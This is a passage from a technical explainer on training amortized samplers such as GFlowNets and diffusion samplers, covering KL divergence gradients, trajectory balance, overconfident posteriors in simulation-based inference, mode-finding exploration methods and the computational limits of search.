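The last point, x_T, is the draw. Image generators work the same way, but they learn from a collection of images. The training program for a diffusion sampler can evaluate the unnormalized density R at any point, but it has neither draws from the target nor the target's normalizing constant (*Outsourced diffusion sampling*, 2025). This makes a diffusion sampler harder to train than an image generator.

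To score a path, the training program compares it with a noising process, which runs from a finished point back to noise. At the optimum, every path satisfies

Z × p(x₀) × P_F(x₁ | x₀) × … × P_F(x_T | x_T₋₁) = R(x_T) × P_B(x_T₋₁ | x_T) × … × P_B(x₀ | x₁)

where p is the density of the initial noise. This is the trajectory-balance condition with densities in place of probabilities, and the same proof shows that the sampler then draws from the exact target. With a finite number of Gaussian steps, the equation can usually hold only approximately. *Adaptive Destruction Processes for Diffusion Samplers* (2025) points out that the noise in the last step alone limits how narrow a peak the sampler can reproduce, unless the network also learns how much noise to add.

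| Method | Training objective | Exact optimum | What training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | Reverse KL | The posterior | Unnormalized weights of the sampler's draws |
| Neural posterior estimation | Forward KL, averaged over simulated data | The posterior for almost all data that the simulator can generate | A prior to sample from and a simulator |
| Sleep phase of wake-sleep | Forward KL, averaged over the model's own data | The posterior according to the current generative model | Draws from that model |
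| Diffusion sampler | Reverse KL or a balance loss, over whole paths | The normalized target, if the steps are flexible enough | Unnormalized density at any point |

### The same optimum with different gradients

Suppose training has almost stopped the four-theory sampler from drawing theory D. The sampler draws D with probability 0.000001, where the posterior gives 0.05, and keeps the other three theories in their posterior proportions. Its reverse KL is about 0.05 and its forward KL about 0.49. The untrained sampler, which draws all four theories equally often, has a reverse KL of 0.41 and a forward KL of 0.35. Training has therefore brought the sampler eight times closer to the posterior by reverse KL but moved it further away by forward KL.

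The gradients differ far more than the values. Neural networks usually represent such a distribution with softmax logits, one number for each theory, whose exponentials are divided by their sum to give the probabilities. Differentiating with respect to the logit of a theory h gives

Reverse KL: Q(h) × ( log [Q(h) / P(h)] − KL(Q ‖ P) )

Forward KL: Q(h) − P(h)

For D, the reverse-KL gradient is 0.000001 × (−10.82 − 0.05), or about −0.000011. The forward-KL gradient is 0.000001 − 0.05, or about −0.05. A step against either gradient raises D's probability, as it should, but the forward-KL gradient is some 4,600 times larger. The difference comes from the factor Q(h) in the reverse-KL gradient, which makes the gradient for a neglected hypothesis shrink almost in proportion to the probability it still has.

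With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the probability of D takes roughly 160 steps to recover to half its correct value under forward KL, and more than 70,000 under reverse KL. In practice reverse KL does even worse, because the program estimates the gradient from the sampler's draws, which carry no information about D until it appears, and it appears only once in a million draws.

### One Gaussian and two peaks

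The four-theory sampler could represent the posterior exactly but failed to reach it. Many variational families can't represent their target posterior exactly. For those families, the direction of the divergence also determines where fully converged training ends up. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks. Forward KL has its minimum between the peaks, while reverse KL has a local minimum at each peak.

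Take a target with two equal peaks, each of standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3.

| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |

Reverse KL is lower for the narrow Gaussian, even though it misses half of the posterior, because reverse KL averages only over the Gaussian's own draws, which all land on plausible hypotheses. Forward KL is high for this fit because half of the posterior's draws fall where the Gaussian has almost no density. It is lower for the wide Gaussian, which covers both peaks but places about 25 per cent of its draws within a distance of 1 from the midpoint, where the posterior has about 2 per cent. A sampler trained with forward KL would therefore propose many hypotheses that fit the data badly.

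If a sampler misses a well-separated mode with posterior probability p but is otherwise correct, its reverse KL is −log(1 − p). This is 0.69 for a mode that holds half of the posterior and 0.05 for a mode like D. For small p it is nearly equal to p, however serious the consequences of the missed hypotheses would be. Forward KL, by contrast, goes to infinity as the probability that the sampler gives the mode goes to zero.

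Restricted families cause other errors, such as variances that are too small when the family treats the parts of a hypothesis as independent. Networks that build a hypothesis in many steps can represent many modes, so the weak gradient is often the more serious problem for them.

### Why trajectory balance on the sampler's own draws is reverse KL

The trajectory-balance loss contains a squared logarithm, so it looks quite different from an average log ratio. With Z_θ = 20, the loss on D's trajectory is (log 0.00002)² ≈ 117, while the loss on each of the others is about 0.003. Despite this large loss, training does not recover D quickly if the trajectories come from the sampler itself.

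Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, and Zimmermann and colleagues proved the reason independently. Whitammer and colleagues had already derived a version of it in an appendix to *Trajectory balance*. Write δ(τ) for the logarithm inside the loss:

δ(τ) = log { Z_θ × P_F(τ) / [R(h) × P_B(τ | h)] }

When trajectories come from the forward policy, the average gradient of the loss δ² with respect to that policy's parameters is

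2 × average of δ(τ) × ∇ log P_F(τ)

The target for whole trajectories is P_B(τ) = R(h) × P_B(τ | h) / Z. The gradient of the reverse KL between P_F and this target is

average of log [P_F(τ) / P_B(τ)] × ∇ log P_F(τ)

The two logarithms differ only by log (Z_θ / Z), which is the same for every trajectory. A constant multiplied by ∇ log P_F(τ) averages to zero, because the probabilities of all trajectories always add up to one. So the first gradient is exactly twice the second, whatever the value of Z_θ.

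In on-policy training, Z_θ does not affect the average direction of the policy's updates, but it reduces their variance. Estimates of the reverse-KL gradient are noisy, so practitioners of variational inference subtract a baseline, often a running average of the log ratio, to reduce the noise. Whitammer and colleagues show that learning log Z_θ by gradient descent amounts to keeping such a running average.

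The result covers only the forward policy, and the two methods differ when training also adjusts the backward policy. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that reverse KL always makes the sampled trajectories more probable under the backward policy, whereas trajectory balance raises or lowers their probability depending on the sign of δ. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) reports a similar limit for diffusion samplers. The log-variance loss, a relative of trajectory balance, penalizes the spread of the log ratio across paths. It is equivalent to reverse KL when training adjusts only the process that turns noise into samples, but not when training also adjusts the noising process or the amount of noise.

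In the D example, the loss of 117 comes up once in a million draws. Because of the equivalence, the average pull on D's logit is the same 0.000011 as before, after halving to remove the factor of two. The average on-policy loss is about 0.003, so it doesn't reveal that D is being neglected. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) derives bounds on the distance from the target in terms of the trajectory-balance error, but they depend on the largest error on any complete trajectory. The paper acknowledges that this often makes them impractical for measuring how close a trained network is to the target.

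### What off-policy training changes

Trajectory balance keeps the same optimum when trajectories come from any source that gives all of them some probability. If the training program draws the four theories equally often, half the average gradient on D's logit has a magnitude of about 2.7, roughly 250,000 times the on-policy figure and more than fifty times the forward-KL figure. It can be so much larger because it is no longer the gradient of reverse KL.

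Reverse KL can also use draws from another source if the program applies importance weighting, which multiplies each term by the ratio of the sampler's probability to the source's. For D that ratio is 0.000001 / 0.25, and the product is 0.000011 again. The weighting leaves the objective unchanged, so its weakness remains, and it adds variance when the two distributions differ a lot.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this on posteriors over causal graphs, whose arrows represent direct influences between variables. They simulated 100 observations from a random graph and used at most five variables, so they could list every graph (about 29,000 for five variables) and compute the exact posterior. The table compares the sampler with the posterior using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is zero for identical distributions.

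| Objective | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform similarly, as the theorem predicts, and both get steadily worse as the number of graphs grows. Off-policy trajectory balance is about 500 times better on five variables. These differences are large for a problem that a computer can solve by enumeration, and they come entirely from training, since all four objectives have the same optimum.

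Forward KL was not the best objective in these experiments either. On a 128 × 128 grid with four modes, the methods that trained the sampler with forward KL found all the modes sooner but converged to an uneven approximation of them. Off-policy trajectory balance found all four and fitted them more accurately. On a molecule task, the correlation between log probability and log reward never exceeded 0.1 with forward KL at any setting the researchers tried. They had no samples from the target and had to estimate forward KL by importance weighting, which may explain part of this failure.

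The source of the trajectories matters as much as the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted samplers to a two-dimensional spiral pattern and varied the share of training trajectories that came from the backward policy, which starts from finished objects. With an even mixture, trajectory balance reached a negative log-likelihood of 20.12 on test data (lower is better). With backward trajectories alone, it reached 20.99, while forward KL reached 20.17. A likely explanation is that the condition Z_θ × Q(h) = R(h) can hold on all the training objects with Z_θ too large and every Q(h) too small, so the remaining probability goes to objects that training never visits. Forward KL has no Z_θ to offset values of Q(h) that are too small.

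Later work has also questioned the ranking of the losses. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) trained GFlowNets directly on several divergences, including both directions of KL, and found that this often converged faster than training on the usual losses. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) proposes a family of trajectory-balance losses for on-policy and off-policy data. For diffusion samplers, *Adaptive Destruction Processes* found off-policy trajectory balance at least as good as a loss that differentiates through the simulated path. Changing the loss doesn't help the sampler find D if no source of trajectories ever proposes it, and much recent research concerns how to find such modes. For example, *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) adds MCMC searches to training.

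### Overconfidence in neural posterior estimation

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that NPE often produces posteriors that are too narrow, although one might expect them to be too wide because forward KL penalizes omissions heavily.

Their measure is expected coverage. A 95 per cent credible region is the smallest set of hypotheses to which the sampler gives a total probability of 0.95. Across many cases simulated from known hypotheses, this region should contain the true hypothesis 95 per cent of the time. A sampler is overconfident if its regions contain the true hypothesis less often than that, and conservative if they contain it more often. The four-theory sampler that has lost D gives A, B and C a total probability of almost 1, but the true theory is among them only 95 per cent of the time.

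Hermans and colleagues prefer coverage to a measure of distance because distance doesn't distinguish overconfidence from conservatism. They show an overconfident and a conservative approximation that a classifier can tell from the true posterior equally well, scoring 0.7 on both, where 0.5 means indistinguishable. The overconfident approximation makes the more serious error because it excludes values that may be right, while the conservative one only fails to exclude some wrong values.

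Hermans and colleagues tested seven algorithms on seven problems, including an epidemic on a grid, a predator–prey model, the masses of two colliding black holes, and the dark matter that disturbs streams of stars. Two of the algorithms, NPE and neural ratio estimation, were amortized. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to recognize which hypotheses and data belong together. The other five algorithms infer one posterior at a time. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized method and training-set size, they trained five networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated cases, at levels from 5 to 95 per cent. For the methods that infer one posterior at a time, they had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations. This took an average of about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for an amortized one.

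The paper plots coverage as curves rather than tabulating percentages, and its main result is qualitative. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made the overconfidence worse, and large ones did not guarantee its removal. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others. No problem had more than three parameters to infer, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse behaviour with more parameters. They also assumed a perfect simulator, so the overconfidence comes from the inference alone.

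This result does not contradict the theorem about the optimum, because the theorem concerns the average over all possible simulated pairs and training uses a finite set. Laplante and colleagues describe the failure as ordinary overfitting, in which a flexible network concentrates its probability around the pairs it was trained on. Suppose that twenty training pairs have data similar to the observation, and that D's posterior probability is 0.05. The chance that none of the twenty came from D is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If none did, a network that fits these pairs closely will give D almost no probability, and the training loss will not penalize this, because the unlimited penalty for omitting a hypothesis applies only to hypotheses that appear in the sample.

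More recent applications show milder versions of the problem. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a network was well calibrated on three parameters and overconfident on a fourth. Calibration improved when the number of simulations rose from 3,000 to 30,000. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) measured coverage in 200 test cases and found it slightly below the nominal level for all three parameters of a damped oscillator.

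### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to average several networks. Hermans and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks, trained separately on the same simulations, consistently had higher coverage than its members did on average, though it could still be overconfident. Giving each network a different resampled training set did not always help, perhaps because each network then trained on fewer distinct simulations.

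Other remedies change the training objective. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) restricts ratio estimation to classifiers that tend to give conservative posteriors, and *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extends this to NPE. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) adds the coverage error to the loss. Coverage error can't be the only term, because a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior has perfect coverage. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) also uses Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about the network's parameters and can work with few simulations.

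Laplante and colleagues replace the average loss on the training pairs with the worst average loss over all distributions within a small distance of them. In practice, this penalizes densities that change sharply near the training pairs. They compared the method with standard NPE, the balanced version and the coverage-based version on four benchmarks, at five training-set sizes each. Standard NPE was overconfident on two benchmarks, even with larger training sets. The balanced version was overconfident on two when simulations were few, and the coverage-based version was conservative on all but one. The new method was conservative or close to exact, except for slight overconfidence on the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations. They trained all the networks without early stopping, a common protection against overfitting, which probably made standard NPE look worse than it would in careful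 use.

In a cosmology problem with only 900 training simulations, standard NPE was severely overconfident. The balanced and coverage-based versions were also overconfident, and the new method came closest to correct coverage. The new method adds about 25 per cent to the training time on a graphics processor, but choosing the strength of the penalty requires repeated training. On the predator–prey model, this raised the total training time from 93 seconds to 1,521.

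## Exploration: how training misses hypotheses it never samples

Training computes a sampler's loss only on the trajectories it visits. If it never visits a mode, the loss can fall to zero even though the sampler gives that mode no probability. Many methods make training visit more hypotheses, and they bring large gains on test problems whose modes follow a regular pattern. When the modes follow no pattern, finding them all takes about as many trials as there are hypotheses, and accuracy does not improve steadily with more computing power.

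### Zero loss on everything visited

If training never visits theory D, the trajectory-balance loss on A, B and C can be zero with the correct Z_θ of 20, but also with Z_θ = 19, which leaves no probability for D. It is also zero for a sampler with Z_θ = 50 that gives A 0.24, B 0.10, C 0.04 and D the remaining 0.62. Zero loss on the visited theories fixes the ratios between their probabilities, but the probability of D depends on how the network generalizes and could be almost anything.

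Rare visits to D hardly help. For the sampler that draws D once in a million times, a Z_θ of 19 instead of 20 lowers the expected on-policy loss from about 0.003 to about 0.00012, although 5 per cent of the posterior is missing. Practically all of the remaining loss comes from the rare draws of D, each with a loss of about 118, so the loss recorded during a run is usually even lower. A run of 96,000 draws has about a 9 per cent chance of including D at all, and if it doesn't, the recorded loss is practically zero.

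A softmax network never gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, so the proof's condition that training can reach every trajectory holds even here. But meeting that condition guarantees little in a finite run. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) makes the general point that coverage alone does not justify using the loss on a finite sample in place of the average loss over the whole training distribution.

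On-policy training also tends to make an early omission worse. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), once training has found the modes that are easy to reach, the sampler draws mostly from them, which lowers the loss there and makes further visits more likely. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing training, documents a run on a grid with four modes. The sampler first drew only from the mode nearest its starting point. It found a second mode after about 4,500 iterations and the other two after about 5,000, so stopping at iteration 4,000 would have missed three of the four. A researcher who worked with the tool said that such sudden discoveries are common.

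The 2025 Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that training can miss hypotheses it never samples. It compares the space of theories to a landscape where height represents probability, and training to a visually impaired person's search for mountains (modes) using only an altimeter. The searcher may guess where to look by analogy with mountains already found. But "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all unless the search covers every spot on the map, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. The proposal plans to include all existing human theories, which ensures that the system evaluates at least those. It says a related error, finding a mode but getting its shape slightly wrong, is easier to handle because estimates of the network's error can be used to widen the safety margin.

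### Random actions, tempering and Thompson sampling

The usual remedies change where the training trajectories come from, which leaves the optimum of trajectory balance as it is.

The simplest remedy is for the program to ignore the policy at each step with a small probability ε and pick an action at random. If the sampler reaches a theory through two binary choices, and it has dropped D but still draws C, it is one choice away from D. With ε = 0.01, D then comes up about once in 1,800 draws instead of once in a million. The benefit shrinks quickly as the number of unlikely choices grows. If a mode lies behind ten successive binary choices that the policy has practically ruled out, the probability that random actions make all ten is about 0.005¹⁰, or 10⁻²³. *Generative Flow Networks* predicts that this naive exploration will miss modes in the very large spaces of scientific problems.

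A diffusion sampler can explore more widely if extra noise is added at each step during training. Sendera, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* on a target made of 25 equal Gaussians. They estimated log Z from the sampler's draws, weighting each draw by the ratio of its target density to the sampler's density. The true log Z is known for this target, so the estimate's shortfall shows roughly how much of the target the sampler misses. Without extra noise the shortfall was 1.07, about what a sampler covering nine of the 25 modes would have, since −log(9/25) ≈ 1.02. With extra noise it fell to 0.42. The noise worked best when it decreased slowly over training. In a similar set-up, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller improvement in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, from 1.01 to 0.96.

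Tempering flattens a distribution by raising its probabilities to a power below one and rescaling them. With a power of one half, a sampler that drew D once in a million samples now draws it about once in 1,600. The program uses the flattened distribution only to propose trajectories, and the loss still compares the original sampler with the original weights. Like random actions, tempering amplifies small probabilities but doesn't indicate where the missing modes are.

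Thompson sampling trains several versions of the policy. For each trajectory, the program picks one version at random and follows it to the end. The versions tend to agree in states that training has visited often and differ elsewhere, so a version that differs from the others can take a series of unusual steps, whereas random actions produce isolated ones. The method requires training several policies, or at least several output layers. Sendera and colleagues list both tempering and Thompson sampling among the methods proposed for GFlowNets, but their benchmarks don't compare either with the other methods.

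### Replay buffers and local search

A replay buffer stores finished hypotheses from earlier in training. The program draws a stored hypothesis, uses the backward policy to construct a trajectory to it, and trains on that trajectory. The draws can favour hypotheses with high reward or those on which the sampler still has a high loss. A mode that training found once therefore keeps contributing to the updates even if the sampler has stopped drawing it. However, the buffer contains only hypotheses that some other process has already found.

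Local search looks for better hypotheses near the ones in hand. In the discrete version that Kim and colleagues use, the program removes the last few pieces of a finished object, rebuilds the rest with the forward policy, and decides whether to keep the new object by comparing its reward with the old one's. Sendera and colleagues developed a continuous version:

1. Draw a batch of points from the sampler.
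2. Start an MCMC chain at each point. The chain uses the gradient of the target density to move towards more probable regions, with some noise.
3. Discard the early part of each chain and store the later points in a replay buffer.
4. Alternate between training on new draws from the sampler and training on trajectories that lead to stored points.

The MCMC steps run only occasionally, and many chains can run in parallel, so local search adds little training time. On the 25 Gaussians, it reduced the shortfall from 0.42 to 0.004.

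That result is for a single target. Sendera and colleagues also tested an amortized sampler, which takes an image as input and draws the 20 hidden variables of a model that could have generated it. Their main measure was the ELBO (higher is better). With trajectory balance and extra noise, the ELBO was −148, and adding local search lowered it to −246. With VarGrad, a log-variance loss that doesn't need an estimate of the normalizing constant Z for each image, it was −103 without local search and −105 with it. They suspect that a separate Z for each input is hard to learn. On this evidence, the gains from local search on a single posterior don't automatically carry over to an amortized sampler.

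Kim and colleagues further object that these methods mostly perturb what the sampler already produces. The methods can reach modes near known ones but seldom reach modes far from anything training has explored.

### A second network that looks for high loss

Kim and colleagues therefore train a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to propose hypotheses on which the main sampler, the Student, has a high loss. The Teacher has its own reward:

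log R_T(h) = average of log [c + w × δ(τ)²] + α × log R(h)

Here δ(τ)² is the Student's trajectory-balance loss on a trajectory to h, averaged over trajectories drawn from the backward policy. The constant c is small. The weight w is 20 if the Student draws h too rarely and 1 otherwise, so the Teacher concentrates on hypotheses the Student undersamples. The second term directs the Teacher towards hypotheses with high reward, with α set to 0.5 in most tests and 0 on the grids.

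In the four-theory example, the Student's loss is 118 on D and almost zero on A, B and C. The weight raises the loss on D to about 2,360. A fully trained Teacher would propose D nearly every time. The Student would then train on D until its loss there fell, which would also lower the Teacher's reward for proposing D. If both networks reach their optima, the Student samples the exact posterior.

The Teacher must also use samples to learn where the loss is high. Unlike a replay buffer, its network may generalize, giving high probability to hypotheses that have never been sampled but resemble known high-loss ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in much larger spaces the Teacher may collapse onto some of the missing modes. Using a Teacher also requires training a second network of the same size as the first.

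Their main exploration test uses deceptive grids. The sampler starts at one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and can stop anywhere. Regions of high reward lie behind walls where the reward is about 200,000 times lower, and a central area with moderate reward draws the sampler away from them. Every cell with the highest reward counts as a mode. Training was limited to 96,000 reward evaluations on the first three grids and 384,000 on the largest. The table gives the average number of modes found over five runs. The last row is a calculation of how many modes would be found with the same number of evaluations by trying cells in random order without repeats.

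| Source of training trajectories | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes in the grid | 676 | 2,601 | 81 | 1,296 |
| Sampler's own draws | 645 | 734 | 7 | 17 |
| Own draws with 1% random actions | 555 | 673 | 7 | 24 |
| Replay, favouring high reward | 676 | 2,165 | 39 | 120 |
| Replay, favouring high loss | 669 | 2,055 | 16 | 47 |
| Teacher | 676 | 2,453 | 51 | 247 |
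| Random order without repeats (calculated) | 676 | 2,601 | 81 | about 477 |

Among the trained methods, the Teacher found the most modes, or tied for the most, on every grid. Random actions did no better than the sampler's own draws on three of the four grids. The first three grids have between 16,383 and 65,535 cells, so 96,000 evaluations were enough to try every cell. The budget for the largest grid covered 37 per cent of its 1,042,685 cells, and a blind search would have found nearly twice as many modes as the Teacher did (last row). The modes on that grid hold about 95 per cent of the total reward, so after training with the Teacher, roughly three quarters of the target distribution lay in modes that no training trajectory had reached.

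The comparison is a little unfair to the trained methods, because a network that learns patterns might succeed on a grid with 10³⁰ cells, where a blind search has no chance. Still, results on these grids don't show that the trained methods search efficiently. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* adds that on grids of moderate size even a uniform policy has a considerable chance of reaching the modes.

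Finding more modes also doesn't necessarily mean sampling them in the right proportions. On the smallest grid, replay by reward found all 676 modes, but its measured distance from the target was about twice that of plain on-policy training (4.54 against 2.20, in units of 10⁻⁵ per cell). The Teacher's distance was 2.13. On the largest grid, the Teacher found fifteen times as many modes as on-policy training, but their distances from the target were nearly equal.

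### The many-well test

The Teacher's clearest success is on Manywell, a 32-dimensional target built from 16 independent pairs of coordinates. Each pair has two wells, or regions of high density, so the target has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 modes. The heavier well holds about 84.5 per cent of a pair's probability. A sampler that draws only from the heavier well of every pair therefore covers one mode, with about 7 per cent (0.845¹⁶) of the total probability, and underestimates log Z by about 2.7.

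| Training method | Shortfall in log Z | Forward KL over whole paths |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler's own draws | 2.68 | 263 |
| Own draws with extra noise | 2.69 | 191 |
| Replay, favouring high reward | 2.70 | 215 |
| Replay, favouring high loss | 2.11 | 46 |
| Teacher with replay, favouring high loss | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The values in the table follow from those Kim and colleagues report. The first three methods fall short of the true log Z by almost exactly as much as a sampler confined to the heaviest mode would. Their error of 2.7 corresponds to missing 93 per cent of the target, even though it is small relative to the true log Z of 164.7. The forward KL shows the omission far more clearly, but researchers can compute it here only because they designed the target and can draw samples from it.

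Sendera and colleagues reached a shortfall of 0.19 on the same target with local search, which uses the density's gradient. When they added a VarGrad-type loss and also used the gradient inside the sampler, their shortfall fell to 0.02 as well. The Teacher doesn't need the gradient, which is an advantage when the target is the output of a simulation that takes a lot of compute.

### Work since the Teacher

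Several groups have since varied the idea of a second network. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, argue that rewarding novelty wastes samples on regions the main sampler already fits. They train the second network to find high-reward hypotheses where the main sampler underexplores, and report better accuracy and faster discovery of modes than earlier methods. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains samplers one after another, each on the reward that remains after subtracting what the earlier ones cover. For diffusion samplers, *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) uses Monte Carlo methods to choose the training trajectories, and *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adapts replay buffers and MCMC searches to discrete spaces.

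Some recent results suggest that the optimizer or the loss causes part of the failure on grids, and that a second network isn't always necessary. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) rescales each parameter update according to how strongly it would change the distribution over trajectories. On the two-dimensional deceptive grids, this alone gave coverage comparable to the Teacher's, while exploring with simple random actions fell far short of full coverage on the larger grid. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) changes how strongly the loss weights the forward policy relative to the backward policy, and reports up to ten times as many modes on its benchmarks.

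These comparisons depend on what the training budget includes. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) compares its update rule with three methods, including the Teacher, that train a second network, and counts that network's updates toward the budget. It also notes that exploration with a finite budget can still concentrate on part of a target with many modes.

### Does more computation reliably improve accuracy?

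The Scientist AI proposal claims that more computing power reliably improves accuracy. This is true in the limit if the conditions of the zero-loss proof hold. Before that limit, the claim is much less certain, even for a sampler that initially covers every mode.

Many diffusion samplers include the gradient of the log target density in each step, so even before training they move towards regions of high density, much as an MCMC chain does. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du et al., 2025) removed this term and tested several objectives on a mixture of 40 Gaussians, measuring the mean discrepancy between the sampler's draws and the target's, which is zero for a perfect match. In one type of sampler, removing the term raised the discrepancy after training from 0.05 to 4.4 with trajectory balance and from 0.07 to 1.5 with reverse KL. The untrained samplers had already covered all 40 modes, so the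 problem was that training lost modes, not that the samplers had failed to explore them.

They then copied a well-trained sampler into a new network that lacked the gradient term and continued training it. The table shows the discrepancy before and after this extra training for two samplers, denoising diffusion samplers (DDS) and controlled Monte Carlo diffusions (CMCD).

| | DDS | CMCD |
|---|---|---|
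| Copy, before further training | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| After further training with reverse KL | 0.333 | 1.827 |
| After further training with trajectory balance | 0.015 | 0.130 |
| After further training with log-variance loss | 0.014 | 0.036 |

More training made the sampler worse in three of the six cases, including both that used reverse KL. Additional training therefore does not always bring a sampler closer to its target, though some combinations of loss and architecture may still improve steadily on some targets.

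He and colleagues also compared neural samplers with parallel tempering, an MCMC method that runs several chains on versions of the target flattened to different degrees and swaps positions between them. The flatter chains move easily between modes, and swapping lets the other chains reach those modes too. Running parallel tempering first and then fitting a diffusion model to its draws took several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations of the target than almost all the neural samplers. For a single posterior, this is a strong reason to use MCMC to find the modes. Training an amortized sampler this way would require MCMC draws for many queries, and the quality of those draws would limit the quality of the network's samples.

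### One theory hidden among N

Search has a limit that no choice of loss removes. Suppose there are N theories, all with weight 1 except one, which has weight N − 1. That theory alone has half the posterior probability. Suppose also that nothing about the other theories indicates which one it is. A training program that has tried k different theories has missed it with probability

1 − k/N

If the program draws independently and uniformly from N theories, the probability that it misses a particular theory in k draws is (1 − 1/N)ᵏ, which is higher than if it never repeated a theory. For large N, this probability is still about 37 per cent after N draws.

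A hundred yes-or-no statements allow about 10³⁰ theories. A million computers, each testing a billion theories per second for a year, would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of finding the heavy one. Until they found it, a sampler that fitted every theory tried so far would normally give it almost no probability, and the sampler's total variation distance from the posterior would stay near 0.5. Doubling the computing power would double the chance of finding the heavy theory but usually leave the distance unchanged. In this example, accuracy would improve suddenly if the search succeeded, and stay flat until then.

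The same argument bounds the number of queries in a continuous space. If we divide each of d dimensions into ten equal intervals, we get 10ᵈ boxes, and a narrow mode could be hidden inside any one of them. Outside that box, the target density and its gradient are the same as if the mode didn't exist, so each evaluation elsewhere rules out only one box. Finding the mode with probability one half takes about 10ᵈ/2 evaluations, or 5 × 10³¹ in Manywell's 32 dimensions. This bound applies to parallel tempering, local search and the Teacher because they all get their information about the target by evaluating it.

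Knowing the formula behind the weights doesn't, in general, let a program avoid this difficulty by reasoning about the formula instead of testing hypotheses one at a time. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby studied belief networks, which describe a joint distribution through many conditional probabilities, each involving only a few variables. In *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993), they proved that even approximating a conditional probability in such a network is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

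A simple construction shows why approximation doesn't help. Take a logical formula F with n yes-or-no variables, set each variable by a fair coin, and toss one more coin, X. Let the observation Y occur in two situations: X is heads and the variables satisfy F, or X is tails and every variable is "yes". If m of the 2ⁿ settings satisfy F, then

P(X is heads | Y) = m / (m + 1)

This is 0 if no setting satisfies F and at least 0.5 if any does. An estimate with an error below 0.25 would therefore determine whether F has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

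Amortization moves computation from the query to the training run, but that does not remove this obstacle either. Even after unlimited training, a network whose size grew only polynomially with the problem would have to answer every such query in one short computation. Complexity theorists consider it very unlikely that any such network could do this. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and leave open the difficulty of the posteriors that scientists or an AI guardrail would need.

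### Generalization from found modes to unseen ones

Real hypotheses have structure, which can ease these limits. In Manywell, for example, the 65,536 modes are combinations of 16 binary choices, so a network that learns both wells in each pair of coordinates can sample combinations that training never visited. The Scientist AI proposal relies on a similar idea when it describes using regularities in the terrain to guess where undiscovered mountains lie.

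The grid experiments give some indirect evidence for this. Kim and colleagues describe replay by loss as a version of the Teacher without a network, because both concentrate on the Student's errors but replay can use only hypotheses that training has already visited. On the largest grid, replay by loss found 47 modes and the Teacher found 247. The difference probably reflects the Teacher's ability to generalize, although the methods also differ in other training details.

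Atanackovic and Bengio examined the question more directly in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024). Their hypotheses were all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, few enough to compute the exact target distribution. They used three rewards of increasing difficulty. The first depends on the number of nodes of each colour, the second on whether nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the third on small groups of fully connected nodes that mostly share a colour. They held out 10 per cent of the graphs for testing. To make the test harder than a random split would, they held out graphs together with every graph that further construction steps could build from them.

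In one experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio trained a network to predict the exact flows or the exact forward policy, without exploration. The sampler approximated the target well, in some cases better than a GFlowNet that could visit every graph. But the exact flow through a partial graph includes the rewards of all the graphs that can follow from it, so information about the test graphs leaked into the training targets. Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge this and say that they wanted to measure how hard the flows are to learn. The experiment therefore shows that a network can represent the pattern once it has the right flows, but not that training would discover an unseen mode.

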